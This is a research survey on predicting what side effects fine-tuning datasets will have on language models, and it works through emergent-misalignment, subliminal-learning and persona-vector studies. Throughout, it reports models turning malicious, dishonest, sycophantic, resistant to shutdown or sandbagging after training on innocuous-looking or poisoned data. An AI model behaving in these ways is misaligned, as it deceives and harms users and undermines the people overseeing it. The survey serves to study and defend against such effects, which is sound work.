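# Predicting before training what a fine-tuning dataset will teach a language model

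## What a fine-tuning dataset leaves open, and what a forecast has to say

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with responses that the model should imitate. Companies use it to teach a model a house style, a specialist subject or a new task. It often also changes how the model responds to prompts unrelated to the dataset, and researchers call such a change a side effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset of business skills used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after deployment.

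A forecast here is a statement about how the fine-tuned model will behave, made without training on the dataset. Forecasting is hard because the same examples usually fit several general patterns of behaviour, and the model may learn one that nobody intended.

### From examples to weights

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after any stretch of text. Its weights, often several billion numbers, determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning takes each prompt x in the dataset with its response y and adjusts the weights so that y becomes more probable after x. In symbols, it lowers the loss

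L = −Σ log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over all the examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to do this: it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them, so that a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, gets a correction with about 65,000 trainable numbers at the commonly used rank of 8. Preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), works from pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point.

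The loss is computed only on the training prompts. Two sets of weights can reach the same loss on several thousand coding requests and still behave quite differently when a user asks for marriage advice. Which set training produces depends on what the model had learned earlier and on how the algorithm updates the weights, and neither is in the dataset.

### Insecure code, old bird names and lists of numbers

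The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper that Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues released in February 2025 and *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. According to their replies to the referees, in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, they removed all comments and searched for any mention of security to avoid pointing out the flaw; the word "exploit" does not occur, and "payload" occurs five times, always inside a function call.

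They then asked the models eight main questions unrelated to code, and 48 more, chosen in advance, to check that the effect was not limited to the first eight. For example, a user might say that they feel bored, or ask what the model would do as ruler of the world. Some answers were malicious, to the point of urging the user to commit suicide. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

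How often it appears varies a good deal. For GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the authors quoted to the referees a rate of 48% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, a figure from follow-up work by Chua and colleagues. One referee pointed out that for every model in the first manuscript except GPT-4o the rate on the 48 additional questions was around 3% or less. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, with a matched dataset of secure code as a control. They sampled 30 answers to each of the eight main questions and had GPT-4o score them for alignment from 0 to 100:

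| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

These are average scores, so they do not convert into a share of bad answers. They do establish that the effect survives on newer models, and that it differs in size from one model to the next. The control column matters too. In Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, harmless code alone cost 11 points, about a third of the fall after insecure code, so some of the damage there came from fine-tuning as such. (The two Qwen models had LoRA training and the two GPT models full-weight training, which may account for part of the difference.)

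Each of the 6,000 rows fits the descriptions "write insecure Python", "hand users flawed work without telling them" and "be malicious", so the data left open which of these the model would learn. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the result, emphasizes that people would describe the training task as "producing insecure code" but the effect as "being generally evil". Even the prompts can affect what the model learns, since the same code had no such effect when the users in the dataset gave an innocent reason for wanting it.

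The pattern the model learns can conveniently be called its objective, though the word is contested. When a *Nature* referee wrote that the model simply infers a latent objective from its training data, Betley and colleagues disagreed strongly. They replied that the bad answers were too varied and showed no sign of serving a goal, and that telling the models they would gain or lose points made no important difference. They preferred to speak of persona traits. "Objective" can be kept if it means only a general pattern of behaviour that a model takes from its training data and applies to new prompts, whether or not the model is pursuing a goal.

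The unintended pattern need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, this produced a model with a nineteenth-century persona that responded as if it were living in that century. The examples fit "use these names for birds" and "answer as a person would have answered when these names were current" equally well. A model that learned the second pattern would give a strange answer when asked what year it is.

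In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that does not mention it, so reading the data gives no clue to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then writes number sequences. The researchers delete every completion with a visible reference to the trait, fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?". The student starts as the same model as the teacher and never sees the instruction, but it may still come to prefer cats. Even knowing the instruction would not always be enough to predict the outcome. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports cases in which the student took up a different trait more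 strongly than the one its teacher had.

### What a forecast takes in

A complete forecast is based on the dataset, the starting model and the training recipe. The recipe includes settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the choice between LoRA and full training.

A dataset's composition matters as well as its topic. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with harmless ones and found that it took about 75% bad examples to produce misalignment with insecure code, but only 25% with bad medical advice, as Betley and colleagues report in the *Peer Review File*.

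Evidence is mixed on how much a dataset's effects depend on the starting model. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 examples that had unexpected side effects on a small model with 1.7 billion weights. They found 6,575 across eight target behaviours. When they fine-tuned five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five, and they conclude that side effects are largely properties of the data. However, the share fell to 53% among datasets whose effect no automated reader had guessed, which are the ones where a forecast would be most useful. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a stronger dependence on the starting model. When snapshots from different points in a model's original training were given the same insecure-code fine-tuning, some became measurably more misaligned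 while others became slightly safer. A forecast based on the dataset alone could not predict that difference, because it would be the same for every snapshot.

Some training settings change the relationship between how well a model learns a behaviour and how much that behaviour spreads to other topics, while others hardly affect it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models on unsafe medical advice and counted unsafe answers to questions about home repairs. Changing the learning rate or the length of training made unsafe medical and home-repair answers rise or fall together, along much the same curve. Training only the last three layers of the network changed the curve, so that less of the unsafe behaviour spread to home repairs once a model had learned the medical behaviour well.

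### What a forecast gives out, and how to score it

The simplest forecast is a named behaviour, such as "this dataset will make the model resist being shut down". The score is the share of correct names, and it means little unless compared with what guessing would achieve. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets and pick the side effect from a list of eight. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time if each dataset had one correct answer, but many datasets induced several of the listed behaviours. When Ye and colleagues accepted any of these as correct, random guessing was right half the time, the researchers 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%. When only the behaviour for which the search had optimised each dataset counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%. The best constant answer is a tougher and fairer standard than random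 guessing. About 67% of the datasets induced resistance to shutdown, so a forecaster who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers' 63%.

A forecast may instead state a rate, meaning the fraction of responses to some set of prompts that will show the behaviour. To test it, one can average the errors between predicted and measured rates, or compute R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average measured rate. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their curve on all their models but one and used it to predict the rates of the one left out. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). These results show what good agreement looks like, but the method is not a forecast in the full sense because it needs the rate inside the training domain as an input, and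 that rate comes from a model that has already had the training.

Someone who wants to clean a dataset needs a risk score for each training example. One such score comes from logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that Ye and colleagues adapted. It compares the probability that a model gives to a response with and without an instruction s to hold some trait:

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x).

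A high score means the trait would make the response more likely, even if the response never mentions the trait. A single row seldom has a measurable effect, so researchers test the scores by training on the high-scoring rows, or on what remains after removing them, and examining the resulting model. Ye and colleagues built one dataset from high-scoring rows for each of their eight behaviours, and only four of the eight passed their final check for a side effect. They had expected a modest success rate because the method was designed for preference training.

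The last kind of output is a score for each later prompt, which indicates where the fine-tuned model will misbehave. The usual measure of how well these scores work is Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1, when two orderings are the reverse of each other, to 1, when they are identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scored prompts by their distance from the training data in the starting model's representations. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the later answers. As the paper predicted, more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers.

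A rank correlation says nothing about size, and the difference can be expensive. Suppose that a company has three customers' datasets and a forecast of how often each fine-tuned model will give harmful answers. The figures are invented:

| Dataset | Forecast rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| B | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| C | 45% | 6% | 39 points |

With n items and a difference d between the two ranks of each item, rho equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Every d here is 0, so rho is 1, a perfect score, but the average error is 20 percentage points. If the company refuses any model with a rate above 5%, it would refuse B and C based on this forecast, although B was well within the limit. A forecast of 3% for all three would have an average error of only 2 points, but it would give no ordering and the company would accept C. The first forecast would help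 a company that can test only one model choose which to test, but neither forecast would work as a rule for accepting or refusing customers. Three datasets are also very little evidence, because a random ordering would be perfect one time in six.

The measured results against which a forecast is scored also contain errors. A language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and when Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the model's. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different results. A forecast may therefore score worse for missing a number that a second measurement would also have missed.

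### Where the information might lie

Researchers disagree about how to forecast what a dataset will teach. Some start from the text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, which suggests reading a dataset for the sort of character who would have written it. Others examine how the starting model represents the text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* locates patterns of activity that control character traits, and measuring these patterns might reveal things that no reader can see. A third group simulates the update with less computation than training requires, by putting examples from the dataset into the prompt or adding a shift to the model's internal activity. Sceptics answer that the outcome depends on details of the model and the run that only actual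 training can reproduce.

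## Forecasting from the intent the data implies

The simplest way to forecast what a dataset will teach is to read it and ask what kind of author would have written the responses. To predict text well, a model must learn something about kinds of authors and their habits, because a security lecturer, a careless student and a saboteur would each continue the same Python file differently. Fine-tuning can make the training responses more probable by making the kind of author who would write them more probable, which also makes that author's other habits more probable. On this view, a reader who correctly infers the author's intent has also inferred the objective the dataset will teach.

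Let z stand for a kind of author. In simplified form, the starting model's probability for a response is an average over authors,

p(y | x) = Σ p(z) p(y | x, z),

where p(z) is the weight that the model gives to each kind before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, each example would multiply the odds of author a against author b by

p(y | x, a) / p(y | x, b),

which is how much more readily a would have given that response to that prompt. (The row score that Ye and colleagues adapted is the logarithm of a similar ratio, with an instruction to hold some trait in place of author a.) Because the ratios multiply, hints too weak to notice in any one row can be decisive over a whole dataset. If every response were only 1% more probable from a than from b, 6,000 of them would multiply the odds by almost 10^26.

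In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, gave an example of how individually harmless training examples can add up. The group added 90 biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. Each fact fits many people, so a reader who checked the rows one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Together, though, the facts fit Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him.

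The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Taken literally, it implies that after a few thousand examples a model would assign almost all its probability to a single author, but models trained on insecure code still give many harmless answers.

### The same code with a different request

The ratio depends on the prompt as well as the response. Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment that kept the insecure code and changed only the prompts, so that the user explicitly requested the code for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. This eliminated the broad misalignment, according to the forum essay *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment*, and Marks and colleagues describe the same outcome.

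Invented figures show how the theory accounts for this. Suppose a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary request with flawed code 60% of the time, and a well-meaning one 2% of the time, through carelessness. Each flawed answer is then 30 to 1 evidence for malice. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, both assistants would supply it nearly every time, so the example is almost no evidence of which one wrote it. A forecaster who read only the responses would have to make the same forecast for both datasets and would be wrong about one of them.

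The control is good evidence that the request matters, but weaker evidence that intent is the reason. Flawed code is more probable once the user asks for it, so the loss probably starts lower and training changes the weights less, whatever the model represents about authors. The model may also have learned to write insecure code on request, which would not affect its answers when someone asks for marriage advice.

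Developers can use this finding whichever explanation is right. In inoculation prompting, they reword the training prompts so that an otherwise undesirable response becomes acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, rather than for real bullying, which would teach the child to bully.

### The persona selection model

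The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who credit the idea to several earlier writers, is the theory behind this kind of forecast. In their account, the language model is like an author writing dialogue, and one of the characters is the Assistant, who replies to the user. For a training example with prompt x and response y, they ask what sort of character would give that reply and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

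Some of the resulting forecasts are not obvious. Suppose a company wants its model to keep its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) secret. It could train the model to say either that it does not know the instructions or that it cannot disclose them. Both answers protect the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the claim of ignorance to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, because the claim is untrue.

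If the available characters come from a model's original training text, changing that text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of discussion about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misaligned AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment shows that p(z) in the formula affects how the Assistant behaves.

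There is also evidence from fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. According to the introduction to Qureshi's interview, when OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment, a model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

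However, bad medical advice could come from a malicious, sarcastic or ignorant character, and the theory gives a forecaster no numbers for weighing these possibilities. It also doesn't explain why the model should change its character at all, when it could learn to give bad medical advice and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn only the narrow task, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. A forecaster couldn't discover this difference by reading the dataset, because it is a fact about training.

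Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They attribute some behaviour very unlike a character's, such as a Claude model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to the limited ability of the model generating the character. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation and attribute the misbehaviour to ordinary learning from the data.

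### How a judge turns reading into a forecast

Researchers usually ask a language model, called the judge, to assess the dataset. They show it a sample of rows, or all of them if the dataset is small, and ask what side effects training on the data would have, without revealing which behaviour they have in mind.

Ye and colleagues separately measure what the dataset does. They fine-tune a model on it, collect the model's responses to prompts that mostly do not mention the behaviour, and have another judge score each response as 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to a written description. They count the dataset as inducing the behaviour only if the average score is above the 95% confidence interval for the starting model.

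The forecast is then scored against the measured behaviour in one of two ways. In the open-ended form, one judge lists four possible side effects, another scores how closely each resembles the measured behaviour, and the highest score is used. In the multiple-choice form, three judges each pick one behaviour from a list that includes the measured one, and the score is the fraction of judges who pick the measured behaviour.

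The open-ended form better matches the situation of a company with a new dataset, which has no list of possible surprises. Its weakness is that the result depends on how lenient the matching judge is, and four guesses allow some hedging. A list removes that weakness but also shows the predicting judge what to look for. In both forms, an answer counts as wrong if it names a different side effect that the dataset also has. Ye and colleagues estimate from a sample, however, that this makes their datasets look only modestly more surprising than they are.

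### An attempt to forecast misalignment

A judge can also give a probability for a named failure, so we can check whether its confidence is justified. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would meaningfully increase a certain failure, such as sycophancy, deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

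Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject, such as finance answers that give exact predictions and hide the uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and GPT-5 kept only those in which the failure was present but a safety reviewer would not flag it. Six more consist of harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public training collections, and most have examples of a failure mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

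To measure a failure, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each and sampled 20 answers per question. They said the failure had emerged if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, all withheld during the forecasters' development. It had 426 forecasting questions, and the correct answer was yes for 95 of them.

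The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Forecaster | What it knows about the new dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 100 rows | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 prompted models (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100 rows | 0.653 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 100 rows | 0.682 |
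| How often each failure emerged in earlier runs | Nothing | 0.713 |
| The same, plus the target model's initial failure rate | Nothing | 0.736 |
| Prompted models that also see weaker models' results | 100 rows and the results of training on it | 0.72–0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' combined forecaster | A judge's report on 100–200 rows | 0.801 |

Forecasts based only on how common each failure is, made without looking at the dataset, beat those of every model that simply read the rows and gave a probability. Reading more rows did not help, and two of the prompted models did best with 100 rows and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

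The combined forecaster divides the work. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report of at most 200 words on any bad patterns and how common they are, without knowing which failure is in question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model toward a named failure. The average of five such readings is γ, and the highest γ over all the failures is B, which stands for the dataset's general push toward misbehaviour. A logistic regression fitted to earlier training runs combines them:

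log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b,

where α is how often the failure emerged in those runs, b is the target model's failure rate before fine-tuning, and all four inputs are on a standardised scale.

The negative weight on γ is hard to interpret because γ and B have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Dropping either one leaves the AUROC at about 0.80. The high correlation also means that the judge gave a dataset nearly the same score whichever failure the question named. B has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged after training. This fits the idea that models pick up a generally bad character, but it also means that the forecaster can recognise a hazardous dataset while predicting little about what the model will learn from it.

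Chen and colleagues' comparisons with and without the reading support the same conclusion. Reading raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 when the forecaster had to decide which datasets would cause a given failure. It made almost no difference (0.841 without it and 0.842 with it) when the forecaster had to decide which failures a given dataset would cause in which models.

The combined forecaster's probabilities were reasonably accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134, where lower is better. Always forecasting 22%, the share of "yes" answers in the test, would have scored about 0.17. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast's.

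Readers have three reasons not to rely too heavily on the headline figure. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of one collection, UltraChat, so the test of reading uses few distinct texts. When the researchers split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. A multiple-choice question also only approximates what a model does in conversation.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to clean datasets. In a mixture of harmless and bad rows, a judge found 2% of the sandbagging rows without the forecast and 21% with it. These rows look like slightly lazy coding help. On 1,000 rows of UltraChat, the method removed 244, which reduced misaligned answers on all four models shown. On GPT-4.1, however, removing 244 rows at random reduced them more. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the method showed no clear advantage over leaving the data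 alone.

### Unpopular tastes

All ten purpose-built bad datasets in that benchmark contain a failure that GPT-5 had confirmed, so a reader had something to find. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) provides a harder test. In its dataset, the user asks an open question about taste, for example in music or architecture, and the assistant names something most people dislike. The answers don't deceive or harm anyone, and the instructions for generating the data never mentioned bad behaviour. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original emergent-misalignment study.

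A control dataset expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force, and it caused notably less misalignment. The difference remained when Woodruff made the answers long enough to include an explanation, and when the preferences were milder. The results also held on another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So the unpopularity of the preferences seems to matter, not only that the assistant expresses them.

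If "intent" is read narrowly, the view fails here, since someone who likes accordion polka remixes intends no harm. Its defenders can reply that the view concerns the author's whole character. A person who answers a friendly question with something almost everyone dislikes may enjoy provoking people, and in the text models learn from, provocation may often appear alongside worse traits. Chen and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to look for a "norm-violating" or flippant persona, so a judge like theirs might flag Woodruff's dataset, although their benchmark contains nothing similar.

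The defenders can also point out that Woodruff had a reason to expect the result. Models already misaligned by other datasets, such as medical disinformation, tended to state unpopular tastes when asked, so Woodruff tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes would make it misaligned. Reasoning about characters succeeded here, but the clue came from questioning misaligned models, and a person reading only the new dataset would not have had it. What the model learns depends on the kind of author it associates with the text before training, and a human reader may imagine a different one.

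This reply has a weakness, because once the result is known, it is easy to imagine a sinister author for almost any dataset. People do much worse beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment itself. The view needs to be tested on predictions made before training, and a commenter on Woodruff's post suggested several cases. In one, the assistant admits to the same unpopular tastes with embarrassment. If the model learns from the author's wish to provoke, that dataset should cause little misalignment, but if unpopularity alone is enough, it should cause about as much as the original.

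## Forecasting from trait directions inside the model

A forecaster can also measure which traits the starting model associates with a text by examining the model's activations, the vectors of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. The further a response lies along the direction for sycophancy, the more sycophantic it tends to be. If the responses in a dataset lie further along a trait direction than the responses the starting model would have written, training on them should increase the trait.

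The starting model might represent insecure code, or a fondness for unpopular music, in partly the same way as malice. Measuring trait directions inside the model could then reveal the overlap, even if no human reader saw anything malicious in the text. The forecaster wouldn't have to guess what kind of person would write such text.

### Finding the direction

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which is also their name for the directions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe its steps:

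1. Write two opposite system prompts, such as one that tells the model to be evil and one that tells it to be harmless, and have the model answer questions under each. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait.
2. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and drop any answer that scores too low on either.
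3. For each remaining answer, average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote. Then average over the answers in each group, which gives h⁺ for the evil answers and h⁻ for the harmless ones.
4. Subtract. The trait direction is v = h⁺ − h⁻.

Both groups use the same questions, so the subtraction mostly removes topic and grammar and leaves mainly the trait.

A model has dozens of layers, and these steps give a different direction at each. To choose one, researchers add a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model writes (this is called steering) and keep the direction that increases the trait most. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried every second layer over most of the network and chose layer 16 in one model and layer 18 in another. The exact choice seems to matter little, because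 when they measured how similar dozens of traits were to one another at different layers, the similarities had an average rank correlation above 0.9 between layers, except at the last layer of one model family.

A forecast uses a direction from before fine-tuning to predict behaviour after it, so the direction has to keep its meaning as the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found good evidence that it does by extracting directions for four traits from 17 snapshots of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, taken during its original training. Usable directions first appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, although the one for humour was barely detectable even at the end. The earliest directions still steered the finished chat model, which had received far more training than a customer's dataset would provide.

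In the same study, different ways of prompting for a trait all produced directions that worked, but they brought out different facets of it. Two forecasters who both measure "evil" may therefore be measuring somewhat different things.

### The projection difference

A response can lie far along the sycophancy direction simply because the prompt calls for warmth, as a request for a wedding toast does. Training on it would teach the model little, because the model would have written something similar anyway. The projection difference therefore compares each training response y with the starting model's own response y′ to the same prompt x:

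ΔP = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v/‖v‖.

Here a is the average activation over the response, N is the number of examples, and the product with v/‖v‖ measures distance along the trait direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sycophancy direction is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8), and a response with activations (4, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. Here are three invented training examples:

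| Prompt | Training response | Model's own response | Projections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a weak business plan | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 4.8 and 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Write a wedding toast | (5, 5) | (6, 4) | 7.0 and 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Confirm a false claim about history | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2.0 and 3.0 | −1.0 |

The average difference is 0.6, so the forecast is that this dataset will make the model somewhat more sycophantic. The toast has the highest projection of the three training responses but contributes almost nothing, because the model's own toast is nearly as flattering. The business plan raises the average most, because the dataset praises the plan and the model would have criticised it. Without that example, the average would fall to −0.4. The method can therefore flag single examples as well as whole datasets, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues list filtering unsafe training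 data among its uses.

The formula assumes that training shifts the model in the average direction of the data. It ignores the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It also gives the same forecast for a dataset where every row is mildly flattering as for one with a few extremely flattering rows and many neutral ones, if their averages match.

### Predicting changes in a model's values

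Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, tested whether projections can predict how training changes a model's values. They define values as general considerations, such as playfulness, that influence the model's answers to open questions. They measured these values with 43,960 queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge decides which value each answer favours, and a statistical model similar to those used for chess ratings converts the decisions into a score for each value. They scored Olmo 3 after every stage of its training, as well as several models fine-tuned on narrower datasets.

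To make the forecast, they built a direction for each of the 265 values, averaged the dataset's projection onto each direction, and ranked the values by these averages. They used the projection difference for ordinary fine-tuning and the difference in projection between the preferred and rejected responses for DPO. They then compared the forecast ranking with the ranking of the measured changes.

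*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short conference paper on the same project, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage. But most of the change at that stage came from Olmo refusing fewer requests. Values such as age-appropriateness usually go with refusing and values such as luxury with complying, so a change in how often Olmo refuses shifts a large part of the list. The researchers think their method is probably detecting this simpler change. The forecast would still have been useful, because a developer would want to know before training that a dataset will make a model refuse less.

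Across all the models, the results were weaker but mostly better than chance. Sun and colleagues compared activations with two alternatives. One was the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the training response more probable. The other was a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the text alone. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning.

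One dataset shows why a forecaster might still want the starting model's activations. Training on buggy code lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values. The text embeddings reflected only harmless programming questions and did not predict these changes, but the activations correlated moderately with them. This is only one dataset, though it is the kind of case where reading the data is least likely to help.

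The method also takes little compute, since using 1% of a dataset gave much the same forecast as using all of it. This suggests that many rows each contain a little of the signal.

Sun and colleagues call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and describe two limits of the method. The value directions share a large general component that many datasets would match, so a positive projection on its own does not imply that the value will increase, and only comparisons between values are meaningful. The projections also do not predict how large a change will be. Three datasets on finance, medicine and sport that cause emergent misalignment had similar projections in one Llama model, and training on them produced similar value rankings, but nothing in the projections indicated that the models would become overtly misaligned.

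Another experiment shows that an average can hide differences between the examples in a dataset. The researchers split some datasets into the half that agreed with the overall change in values and the half that opposed it. Training on the agreeing half alone strengthened the change, even with fewer examples. Training on the opposing half produced weaker, less predictable changes. The researchers conclude that the strength and coherence of the data also matter, and their method measures neither.

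### How 66 values affect one another

Sun and colleagues tested a limited number of datasets, and refusals dominated many of the changes. Liu and colleagues ran a larger, more controlled experiment in which they trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on all the other values.

They started from 211 principles in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reduced them to 66 values testable in a single conversation, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. For 49 of these, they found enough public preference data to build separate DPO datasets of 4,000 pairs each. They also generated 5,000 examples per value for supervised fine-tuning. The starting models were two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion weights.

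To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge scores how far a model's actions follow a given value, from 0 to 1. If the score was a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

G is 0.5 for a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which closes half of the gap to 1, and −0.5 for a fall from 0.6 to 0.3, which closes half of the gap to 0. Each combination of starting model and training method gives a matrix of effects for 49 trained values and 66 measured values.

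The side effects were substantial. DPO training of the smaller Qwen model had an average effect of 0.33 on the trained value and an average absolute effect of 0.18 on other values. One value lost nearly 80% of its initial score.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrices. Each of their five predictors represents a value as a vector:

| Predictor | How it represents a value |
|---|---|
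| Description embedding | A text-embedding model converts the written definition into a vector |
| Behaviour embedding | The same model converts responses that support and oppose the value, and the researchers average the differences |
| Weight difference | They fine-tune one copy of the starting model on supporting responses and another on opposing ones, then subtract the weights |
| Persona vector | They subtract the average activations for opposing responses from those for supporting ones |
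| Gradient | They average the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations over pairs of supporting and opposing responses |

Computing the weight difference requires some training, but only on generic examples of the value. For every predictor, the forecast for a pair of values is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A high similarity predicts that training on one value will also strengthen the other.

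The best activation-based methods had an overall rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Written definitions of the values reached only 0.05, so they were almost useless for predicting whether one value would affect another. Examples of behaviour did substantially better than definitions, even with the same embedding model, but worse than activations. Part of the activation-based methods' advantage over definitions therefore comes from using examples of what a value looks like in practice.

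No predictor of this type could reach a correlation of 1, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one trait can affect another more than the reverse. For instance, training a model to handle crises well might make it more cautious everywhere, while training it to be cautious might do little for its handling of crises. Liu and colleagues estimate that this symmetry limits the correlation to about 0.89, so most of the gap between 0.45 and 1 has some other cause.

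A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to test first. If forecasts and effects follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, the forecast will put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 52% for a correlation of 0.05. A company that tested the tenth of value pairs with the highest forecasts would find about three in ten of the largest actual increases, compared with one in ten if it tested a random tenth. It would still miss the other seven, so it could not safely skip the remaining tests. The correlation also covers the whole matrix, but a company training on a single value needs the right order within one row, where the forecast may be more or less accurate.

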